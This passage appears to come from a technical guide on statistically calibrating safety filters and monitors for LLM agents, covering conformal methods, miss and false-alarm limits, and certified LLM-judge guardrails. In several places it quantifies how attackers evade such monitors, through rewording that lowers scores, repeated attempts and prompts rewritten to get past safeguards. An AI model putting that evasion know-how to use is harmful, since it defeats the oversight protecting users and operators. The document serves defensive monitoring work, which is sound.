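Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a filter that flags an agent's reply if it resembles retrieved text too closely. For each of two models, Xiao set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies. Xiao then tried the filter on 192 new harmless replies from each model, with the requests worded differently and the source records in a different format. It flagged 15 replies (8%) from one model and 69 (36%) from the other. An earlier test had used the same request templates for calibration and testing, and the filter had raised no false alarms.

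The 192 calibration replies also gave weaker evidence than 192 independent replies would have, because they answered only 24 request templates and replies to the same template tend to be alike. Finding no false alarms in 192 independent replies would have put a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the false-alarm rate. With 24 independent replies the limit would be about 12%, so bad luck could explain the 8% but probably not the 36%. The same problem arises when an agent's filter scores every step, because the steps of one task are related. An operator should set aside whole tasks for calibration and not count each step as a separate item.

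Fresh calibration data can reduce false alarms when traffic changes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. On two kinds of harmless text missing from its training data, it falsely flagged 12% to 92% of items, depending on the model. After the researchers adjusted its scores using 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data, the rate fell to 4.1% or less.

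### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues deal with bad luck in the sample by raising the threshold. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses a limit α on the false-alarm rate and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance that the true rate will exceed α anyway. The method has four steps:

1. Split the known harmless items at random into two halves. Train the filter on one half, together with the harmful items, and hold back the other half, which contains *n* items.
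2. Score the held-back items and sort the scores from lowest, *T*₍₁₎, to highest, *T*₍ₙ₎.
3. For each position *k*, calculate the chance *v*(*k*) that a threshold at *T*₍ₖ₎ would break the limit.
4. Choose the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most δ, and flag every future item that scores above *T*₍ₖ₎.

An operator whose filter is already trained can skip the split and hold back all the harmless items, as long as none of them was in the training data.

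To find *v*(*k*), let *q* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. In the running example, with α = 1%, *q* is 2.33. A threshold at *T*₍ₖ₎ breaks the limit if it lies below *q*, and that happens when at least *k* of the held-back scores lie below *q*. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

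where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The formula contains no *q*, so the operator doesn't need to know it or assume anything about the shape of the score distribution.

With 1,000 held-back items, α = 1% and δ = 5%, a threshold that leaves five items above it has a 6.6% chance of breaking the limit, which exceeds δ. Leaving four above it reduces the chance to 2.9%, so the algorithm sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. About one calibration set in 100 then leads to a true rate above 1.2%.

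This caution lowers the catch rate, though by less when the sample is larger:

| Harmless items held back | Held-back items above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |
| Exact distribution known | – | 1% | 75% |

The operator can also repeat the random split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. In simulations by Tong and colleagues, this reduced misses while keeping false alarms within the limit. But the algorithm does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of the harm, so a poor filter will meet the limit and still miss most of it.

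### The smallest usable sample

The safest position for the threshold is the highest held-back score, where *k* = *n* and the sum has only one term:

*v*(*n*) = (1 − α)^*n*.

This is the chance that all *n* scores lie below *q*. If it exceeds δ, every lower position fails too and the algorithm has no solution. The sample must therefore satisfy (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

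*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Harmless items needed with δ = 5% | Harmless items needed with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

Making the limit ten times as strict requires about ten times as many items, while cutting δ from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more. For δ = 5%, the minimum is roughly 3/α items. The same arithmetic gives the 3/*n* limit for a random audit that finds no harm.

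Using only the minimum number of calibration items is unwise, because the threshold then depends on a single score. With 299 items in the running example, the filter's catch rate would be below 35% for one calibration set in ten.

Most services have plenty of harmless items, but checking thousands of them takes work. When harm is rare, the operator can skip the checking and calibrate on random traffic. The algorithm then limits the share of all traffic that is flagged. Any useful filter flags a smaller share of harmless items than of all traffic, so the false-alarm rate stays within the same limit. In the running example, 10,000 unchecked items would include about ten harmful ones, and the average catch rate would fall only from 73% to about 72%.

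Medical researchers often have too few cases for such a guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 31 mesothelioma patients. A researcher who wanted to misclassify at most 5% of such patients, with δ = 5%, would need to hold back 59. Tong, Xia and colleagues also offer a version with no minimum sample size, which assumes that the features of both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The operator of a safety filter should be wary of this version, because a 0.1% limit depends on the extreme tail of the harmless scores, and a few hundred items reveal very little about whether that tail is normal.

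### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction uses ranks in a simpler way. The operator again needs a calibration set of *n* harmless items that played no part in training. For a new item *x* with score *s*(*x*), the conformal p-value is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration items scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

The filter flags the item if *p*(*x*) is at most α. A high score gives a low p-value, because few harmless items score as high.

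Suppose there are ten calibration items, with these scores:

−1.4, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8

| Score of new item | Calibration items scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 4/11, or 36% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2/11, or 18% |
| 2.6 | 0 | 1/11, or 9% |

With a 10% limit, the filter flags only the last item. With a 5% limit, it can't flag anything, because no item can have a p-value below 1/11 (about 9%).

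If the new item is harmless and exchangeable with the other ten, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest score. The new item therefore has a 1/11 chance of scoring highest, and its p-value would then be 1/11. The same reasoning applies to every rank, so a harmless item has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. The extra 1 in the formula is there to include the new item itself. Without it, an item that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the filter would flag it however strict the limit, even though a harmless item has a 1/11 chance of scoring that high.

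The formula includes calibration items that score the same as the new one, so ties make flagging less likely. This keeps the guarantee valid for coarse scores, but the false-alarm rate may fall well below the limit.

A p-value compares an item with harmless traffic alone. It doesn't account for how common harm is, so it is not the probability that the item is harmless. In the running example, an item that scores 2.33 has a p-value of about 1%, but its chance of being harmful is only 1.2%.

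### Two kinds of guarantee

The conformal rule needs far fewer items than the umbrella algorithm. To flag anything under a 1% limit, it needs 99 calibration items instead of 299. It can manage with fewer because it promises less, as a comparison with 1,000 calibration items shows:

| Rule | Calibration items above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
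|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 1% of the sample | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Flag if the conformal p-value is at most 1% | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Umbrella algorithm with δ = 5% | 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The conformal guarantee limits the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Some sets give a true rate of 0.7% and others 1.3%, but the average is at most 1%. The umbrella algorithm's guarantee applies to the one set the operator has, and holds with probability 1 − δ.

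*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the true rate varies around that average. If no scores are tied, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. Its relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(*n*α), so a 1% limit needs ten times as many calibration items as a 10% limit for the same relative accuracy. The paper notes that with 1,600 items and a 1% limit, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible. Under the beta distribution, the chance is about 3%. In the running example, a rate of 1.5% would mean about 5,000 extra false alarms every day until the next calibration, because the same threshold applies to every item.

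A guarantee that holds on average is enough for an operator who recalibrates often with fresh items, because thresholds that give too many false alarms are balanced by others that give too few. An operator who sets a threshold once and keeps it for a year has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-probability guarantee also requires the calibration items to be independent.

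Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, they are valid for all limits at once. With 1,000 calibration items and δ = 10%, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%. The umbrella algorithm covers only one limit, chosen in advance, so the adjusted p-values are more useful if the operator wants several, such as one for sending items to review and a stricter one for blocking them.

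### A test on email

Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on 39,935 public emails, some legitimate and the rest phishing or spam. They scored the emails with three models: BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they simply asked for a probability of phishing. They set the ordinary threshold on a validation set containing 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal one on a separate set of 2,000. The limit on false alarms was 1% in both cases:

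| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Catch rate, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Catch rate, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the limit for all three models. With GPT-4o, however, it made the filter miss more of what it was meant to catch, because the model used only ten different scores. One threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and the next one up gave 0.1%, so GPT-4o would have had the same threshold under a 0.1% limit as under a 1% limit. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this version of the filter.

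They also tried two standard ways of recalibrating scores on the validation set, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Neither changed any results for Claude or GPT-4o. Both methods change the scores' values but keep their order, so they can't separate emails that share a score.

It's less clear why Claude's ordinary threshold missed its target by so much. At a true rate of 4%, we would expect about 68 false alarms among the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the limit allowed only 17. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Perhaps the validation emails differed from the test emails, or the tuning rule mishandled tied scores. The conformal correction is tiny. With 2,000 calibration items, it allows 19 above the threshold instead of 20, so much of Claude's improvement probably came from something else.

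Finer scores help more than a different way of choosing the threshold. Averaging three random GPT-4o answers per email raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and the catch rate to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A single random answer per email caught only 28.5%. Breaking ties at random, which resembles choosing randomly between two neighbouring thresholds, raised the catch rate to 80.0% with 1.1% false alarms, but the decision on 17.2% of emails depended on the random number.

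Bista and colleagues also convert p-values into levels of intervention. The system clears an email with a p-value above 10%, sends one between 1% and 10% to an analyst, escalates one between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and blocks anything lower. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails should then face any intervention, and at most 0.5% should be blocked. In the running example, the 10% limit would still allow about 100,000 flags a day.

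The catch rates may not carry over to harder tasks. A simple classifier correctly identified which public collection an email came from in 97.7% of cases, using only the text, so the models may have recognised the collections as well as the phishing. About 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam.

### Limiting the share of flags that are false

Reviewers see only flagged items, so an operator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. With many flags, it is close to one minus the precision.

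Unlike the false-alarm rate, it depends on the base rate. The table compares a 1% false-alarm cap with a threshold chosen so that half of the flags are false:

| Harmful items a day | Share of flags that are false under the 1% cap | Threshold at which half of flags are false | Flags a day at that threshold | Catch rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.08 | fewer than 1 | 2% |
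| 1,000 | 93% | 3.39 | about 700 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 2.13 | about 32,300 | 81% |

As harm becomes more common, a limit on false discoveries and a fixed penalty for each error both make the filter stricter, while a quota makes it more lenient. But when harm is rare, the limit on false discoveries protects reviewers' time by letting most of the harm through.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can find such a threshold without knowing the base rate. The operator collects a batch of *m* items, sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, and finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *i* × *r* / *m*, where *r* is the target false discovery rate. The filter then flags the *i* items with the lowest p-values. Suppose five items have p-values of 0.1%, 0.8%, 2%, 20% and 60%, and the target is 10%. The limits given by *i* × *r* / *m* are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, so the filter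 flags the first three items.

If the filter flags every item with a p-value of *t* or less, it will flag at most about *m* × *t* harmless items by chance. The share of false alarms among *i* total flags is therefore at most about *m* × *t* / *i*, and the procedure keeps this below *r*. More harm in the batch means more low p-values, which raises *i* and so allows a less strict threshold.

Conformal p-values complicate the argument because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate to at most *r* times the share of harmless items in the batch. Other methods are less robust. Fisher's method, for example, pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a large batch three times the size of the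 calibration set, this test would raise a false alarm 20.5% of the time when designed to do so 5% of the time.

The procedure needs many more calibration items than a false-alarm cap does. In the running example, the lowest possible p-value with 1,000 calibration items is 1/1,001. For a target of 50%, the filter could flag items with that p-value only if at least about 2,000 of the day's million items scored higher than every calibration item. Typically only about 1,500 would, so the filter would flag nothing on most days. With 100,000 calibration items, about 35 of them would score above 3.39, which is enough to place the threshold fairly accurately.

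This guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a high-probability guarantee for a related problem, in which a model answers only when it is confident and the operator wants to limit the share of those answers that are wrong. For a filter, the operator would fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds in advance, count the false flags at each in a labelled sample, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of flags that are false. Each limit must fail with probability at most δ/*K*. The operator then uses the lowest threshold whose limit meets the target, or gets no threshold if none does.

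Dividing δ by *K* accounts for the risk that an operator who tries many thresholds will pick one that looks good only by chance. The method's pseudocode omits this division and tries every observed score as a threshold at the full δ, which the proof doesn't cover.

Only flagged items affect these counts, so the operator can use reviewers' verdicts without labeling unflagged traffic. In the running example, a threshold of 3.39 produces about 700 flags in a day, of which about 350 are false. With 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the upper limit on the false share is about 55%. If reviewers wrongly dismiss some harmful items, the estimated false share is too high, which makes the limit more cautious.

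Unlike the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, this method doesn't adjust to each new batch. It relies on harmful items staying as common as they were in the labelled sample. If harmful items fell from 1,000 a day to 100, a threshold of 3.39 would still produce about 350 false flags a day but only 35 correct ones, so 91% of the flags would be false.

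## How can a limit on misses be guaranteed?

The methods for limiting false alarms also work for misses if the operator calibrates on harmful items instead of harmless ones. But harmful items are much harder to collect. In the running example, only 1,000 of the million daily items are harmful, and the operator doesn't know which.

### Few cases, often of the wrong kind

In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the filter missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions, or nine. If the true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, about 95% of samples of 52 will have a miss rate within 1.96 standard deviations of *m*. The observed 17.3% falls in that range when

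|0.173 − *m*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) / 52),

which holds for any *m* from about 9% to 30%. A promise needs only an upper limit, and the lowest one these data support with 95% confidence is about 28%. Estimating the rate to within 2.5 percentage points would take about 880 cases.

The 3/*n* limit for audits that find no harm also applies to tests with no misses. For 52 cases the exact figure is 5.6%, so even a perfect result would not have established a 5% miss cap. Each miss in the test raises the number of cases required:

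| Misses in the test | Cases needed to establish a 5% limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

Developers can generate as many synthetic cases as they want. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, which gives a range of 4.4% to 7.3% for the true miss rate. This range is much narrower than the one for the 52 real cases and doesn't overlap with it, but the two sets test different behaviour, and a precise miss rate for one kind of harm can be a poor guide to another.

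The range may also be too narrow if the cases come in families, each written from one template. As a rough correction, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) divides the number of cases by 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, where *c* is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. If the 1,000 synthetic attempts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 294 independent cases, and the range would widen to 3.6–9%.

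If an operator instead calibrates on harmful items that reviewers have confirmed in real traffic, the threshold will be too high, because reviewers mostly see what the filter flags and rarely see what it misses. In the running example, every harmful item that reviewers confirm under the quota scores above 2.35. A threshold that misses 5% of those items is about 2.46, and it misses 30% of all harmful items. Random audits avoid this bias, but they find harmful items very slowly.

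Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their attack prompts may not resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur instead compared two collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows only that the attack prompts differ from ordinary use, which they were never meant to resemble.

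If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal. Kaur therefore treats a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each in light of the last.

A few campaigns can still be informative. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones. One failed campaign then makes the odds that the system is strong nine times as high. If a weak system gave a harmful answer to one fixed prompt in 1,000 and a strong one to one in 2,000, getting the same evidence would take about 4,400 prompts. But Kaur invented the 90% and 10% figures, and an operator would have to measure such rates on systems already known to be weak or strong.

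### Conformal risk control

Suppose the operator does have a representative sample of *n* harmful items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum, *B*, and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a filter, the simplest loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The operator picks the highest threshold *t* for which

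*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(*t*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *R*(*t*) is the average loss on the calibration items and α is the limit. For simple misses this becomes

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 52 harmful items and a 5% limit, the operator can allow one miss, because one miss gives 2/53, or 3.8%, while two give 3/53, or 5.7%. The threshold therefore goes just below the second-lowest of the 52 scores. With fewer than 19 items, even zero misses would not satisfy the formula, so the filter would have to flag everything.

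To see why the method works, suppose the operator could add the next harmful item to the calibration set and choose a threshold that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 items at or below α. If the items are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. But the operator can't see the new item, so the formula uses the maximum loss, *B*, in its place. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

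The loss can also reflect severity. Suppose the operator has 99 harmful cases and counts a missed weapons request as 1 and a missed insult as 0.2. A 5% limit then allows a total loss of 4, which could be four missed weapons requests or 20 missed insults. The guarantee applies to this weighted loss, so it no longer limits the plain miss rate to 5%.

The last step of the argument fails if a stricter threshold can increase the loss. This can happen when the loss counts harmful items that reviewers never reach, because a stricter threshold may produce more flags than they can read. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold gets stricter, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. An operator can repair the method by replacing each item's loss with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this is useful only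 if a stricter threshold rarely increases the loss.

### On average or with high probability

Like the conformal limit on false alarms, this guarantee holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on marking polyps in medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyps' area and using 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

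*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives the high-probability version. The operator calculates an upper confidence limit on the true miss rate at each threshold, then uses the highest threshold where this limit is below α both there and at every stricter threshold. Because raising the threshold never lowers the miss rate, the operator can compare any number of thresholds without dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. The filter's training data may come from a different source, but the calibration data must match future traffic.

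For a 5% miss limit in the running example, the two versions compare as follows. The high-probability version may fail for at most 5% of calibration sets, and the flag counts are medians over possible calibration sets:

| Harmful cases | Misses allowed, average version | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Flags a day | Misses allowed, high-probability version | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
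| 52 | 1 | 26% | 127,000 | no valid threshold | 1,000,000 |
| 200 | 9 | 45% | 91,000 | 4 | 157,000 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 89,000 | 38 | 109,000 |

If the exact distribution were known, the filter would raise about 88,550 flags. Under the high-probability version, increasing the number of harmful cases from 200 to 1,000 reduces flags by about 48,000 a day, which may justify finding the additional cases.

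### Monitoring an answer while the model writes it

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both versions on a monitor that scores a model's output step by step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. They used three kinds of data:

| Data | What counted as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong answer | A model trained to check reasoning steps |
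| Conversations in which people attacked a model | A successful attack | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| FineHarm, single requests and answers | A harmful answer | A small model trained on this kind of data |

The comparison included two sequential tests, which use a separately trained estimator for each step and raise an alarm when the whole history of scores looks sufficiently like an unsafe one. When the limit was on false alarms, both versions of the simple threshold stayed within it on every dataset, but one of the sequential tests exceeded it on Mistral's answers at the 5% and 10% settings.

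On the maths problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong answers overall than the simple thresholds, but raised their alarms later. The thresholds raised theirs after about half of the steps. For an agent, the later alarm could come after a deletion instead of before it.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. The best monitors caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm, but less than 80% of the successful attacks scored by Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probability that Mistral gave to its least likely word fragment in each step as a score, which needs almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught roughly half of the wrong answers, while the trained checker caught over 90%.

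The appendix reverses the method to limit misses, using only the unsafe calibration examples. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to high false-alarm rates, especially with Claude. Schirmer and colleagues link this to Claude's larger share of correct answers (90%, compared with 26% for Mistral). That share can't be the whole explanation, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only over correct answers. Perhaps a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. Claude also makes fewer mistakes to calibrate on, so the threshold has to be set more cautiously.

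The miss experiment covered only maths, so it provides no direct evidence about harmful content. Under the guarantee, even an alarm on the final step counts as a catch, so an operator who needs to stop an agent in time would have to count late alarms as misses.

### A guardrail that gives no score

Many filters are general-purpose language models that reply only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no threshold to move. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* changes the model's written instructions instead. Its simpler method has three steps:

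1. Use training data to write 20 different sets of instructions.
2. Test each on separate attacks and calculate an upper confidence limit on its miss rate. The total chance of failure is 10%, so each of the 20 limits may fail with probability 0.5%.
3. Among the instructions whose limit meets the target, choose the set that lets through the most harmless items.

Dividing the chance of failure by 20 is necessary here because instructions have no natural order from lenient to strict. It also makes the test harder to pass. A set of 149 attacks can certify a 10% limit only if the instructions miss at most five, or 3.4%. With 903 attacks, they can miss up to 67, or 7.4%.

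The simpler method found nothing it could certify in four of 12 settings. A second method, CRISP, rewrites the instructions over up to 20 rounds, using feedback about their errors. Since repeated feedback could let the search overfit to the certification attacks, CRISP restricts how much each test reveals about them. It certified a set of instructions in all 12 settings, with these results on new data:

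| Model used as filter | Limit on missed attacks | Hidden instructions in documents: attacks missed | Harmless documents allowed | Direct attacks: attacks missed | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 2% | 58% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 11% | 86% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 20% | 86% | 11% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
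| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

Every miss rate is within its limit, but in the top row the filter blocks 42% of harmless documents. At that rate, the operator in the running example would stop about 420,000 harmless items a day. With the newer model and the same limit, the operator would still stop about 220,000. The direct-attack figures come from 55 attacks and 77 harmless prompts, so the 100% in the bottom row is an imprecise estimate.

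To test the guarantee, the researchers redrew the document data 50 times. With a 20% limit on misses, CRISP certified instructions on 49 of the draws. All 49 met the limit, and their average miss rate was 9%. The method is evidently cautious, although the draws overlap because they all come from one collection.

The guarantee does not cover attackers who keep trying. In a separate test, the researchers gave an attacker up to 100 reworded versions of each of 30 attacks. Instructions from an ordinary optimiser, which had no limit on misses, let through at least one version of 80% of the attacks within 40 tries. Instructions from CRISP with a 10% limit let through at most 7% (two attacks) after 100 tries. This is encouraging, but with only 30 attacks tested, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

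### When the underlying error is too high

Some limits are out of reach however good the calibration data are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies models that may decline to answer, with a limit α on the average error of the answers they give. If the model's average error on all questions is μ and μ exceeds α, it must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

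of them. The reason is simple accounting. Suppose the model declines a share *f*. The answers it gives contribute at most α(1 − *f*) to the total error, and the ones it withholds contribute at most *f*, even if all of them would have been wrong. So μ can be at most α(1 − *f*) + *f*, and solving for *f* gives the formula.

One large model in Kotte's tests had an average error of 24% when picking out names in news text. It would have to decline at least 15.6% of the texts to bring that down to 10%. On a set of factual questions where models averaged 80% error, the minimum share to decline was 78%. These minimums assume that the model identifies exactly which answers are wrong. With realistic confidence scores and finite data, the best of three statistical methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score at strict limits.

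For a safety filter, the formula applies to a limit on the harmful share of passed items, not to a miss cap. Suppose the operator in the running example promises that at most 0.1% of passed items will be harmful, and harmful items then rise to 2% of traffic. Even a perfect filter would have to flag about 1.9% of all items, or 19,000 a day, so no filter could meet the promise with a quota of 10,000 a day.

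Kotte also tested thresholds calibrated on one dataset by applying them to another. The thresholds broke the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's average error on the new dataset exceeded that limit.

### Every limit has a flag rate

A miss cap is always achievable, because a filter that flags everything misses nothing. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, notes that a conformal certificate on an agent's violations may hold only because the filter blocks every action. The certificate alone doesn't distinguish that filter from a good one. The table shows what a 5% miss cap requires in the running example if the harmful and harmless averages are closer together or further apart than three standard deviations:

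| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the score is useless) | 5% | 95% | 950,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 74% | 741,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 362,000 |
| 3 | 5% | 8.8% | 88,550 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.9% | 10,200 |

All five filters could have the same guarantee, but only the last comes close to the quota of 10,000. An operator who is told that a filter misses at most 5% of attacks therefore also needs its flag rate to know whether it is usable.

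Conformal risk control can also determine when a model should defer to a more cautious model or a person, as in *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The main model acts alone if its preferred option scores far enough above the alternatives. Otherwise, the reviewer chooses between that option and those that scored close to it. The calibration limits the average loss, and the reviewer receives as many decisions as that limit requires.

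A low flag rate can also be misleading if harm is defined too narrowly. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) derives a high-probability limit on the risk of a model's answers, but it defines that risk by the score of the same guardrail model that screens the answers. A harmful answer that the guardrail scores as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk, so the limit can hold even when such answers get through.

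Protection against attackers raises the flag rate further. Ray shows that a certificate from ordinary calibration does not apply when an attacker can alter what the filter sees, and that guarding against even a bounded attack requires a safety margin. In the running example, suppose attackers can reword any harmful request to score half a point lower. The miss rate at the old threshold of 1.36 would rise from 5% to about 13%. To restore the 5% limit, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.86, which would raise flags from about 88,550 to 197,000 a day.

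## Can one filter keep both limits as traffic changes?

The filter in the running example can't meet both a 5% miss cap and a quota of 10,000 flags a day. To miss only 5% of 1,000 harmful items, it has to flag 950 of them. That leaves room for 9,050 false alarms among 999,000 harmless items, a false-alarm rate of 0.906%. The threshold would have to lie at least 2.36 standard deviations above the harmless mean and at least 1.64 below the harmful mean, so the two means would have to be at least

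Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.00906) + Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 2.36 + 1.64 = 4.0

standard deviations apart. They are 3 apart.

To check a real filter without assuming normal distributions, an operator can set the threshold to meet the miss cap, count the flags it would have produced on a recent day, and compare that count with the quota.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which the operator must choose which limit to guarantee. The cascade can cap the share of items sent to a second model that needs more compute, and then make as few errors as possible, or it can cap the error rate and then use the second model as little as possible. The cap on second-model use can always be met, because a cascade that never calls the second model satisfies it. The error cap may be impossible to meet, in which case the procedure returns no policy.

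### When the limits conflict

One option is a better filter. Moving the means from 3 to 4 standard deviations apart would cut misses from 25% to about 5% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another option is to increase the number of reviewers, here from 21 to about 185.

The operator could also automate part of the review. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful items and therefore flags about 173,000 items a day. To meet both limits, a second automatic stage would have to clear about 95% of the false alarms and release no more than 3% of the harmful items. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode clears enough false alarms, but it releases 11% of the dangerous actions.

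The last option is to restrict the service. With the same mix of traffic, the filter could meet both limits for about 113,000 items a day, so the operator might offer the riskiest features to only a ninth of current traffic. An operator who can do none of these things has to give up one limit and should choose which. Otherwise the team's capacity will determine it, because flagged items that nobody has time to read either go through or stay blocked.

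### When items change in appearance

The content of traffic can change as well as its base rate. Suppose a news story about a poisoning prompts 50,000 harmless questions a day about toxins, which replace other harmless traffic and have scores that average 2 instead of 0. At the old threshold of 2.33, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.8% and flags rise to about 28,800. A quota keeps flags at 10,000 by raising the threshold to 2.98, which lowers the catch rate from 74% to 51%.

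Suppose rewording lowers each harmful score by half a point, as in the earlier example. At a threshold of 2.33, the catch rate drops from 75% to 57%, but the number of flags falls only from 10,740 to about 10,560. The quota does no better, with a catch rate of 56%. Rewording can also make a real classifier less accurate. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a small model to sort plainly worded prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories. Its accuracy was 78.5% on such prompts and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards.

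A simple bound limits how badly a guarantee can fail. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the old and new harmless traffic are a distance ε apart, a conformal threshold with limit α satisfies

false-alarm rate on new traffic ≤ α + ε,

because "the filter flags this item" is one such event. In the poisoning example the distance between the score distributions is 3.4%, so the bound is 4.4%, and the actual rate is 2.8%. The same reasoning applies to misses. Rewording moves the harmful scores a distance of 19.7%, so a miss rate of 25% could rise to at most 44.7%. It actually rises to 43%. The operator can estimate the first distance from ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless, but estimating the second takes a fresh sample of attacks.

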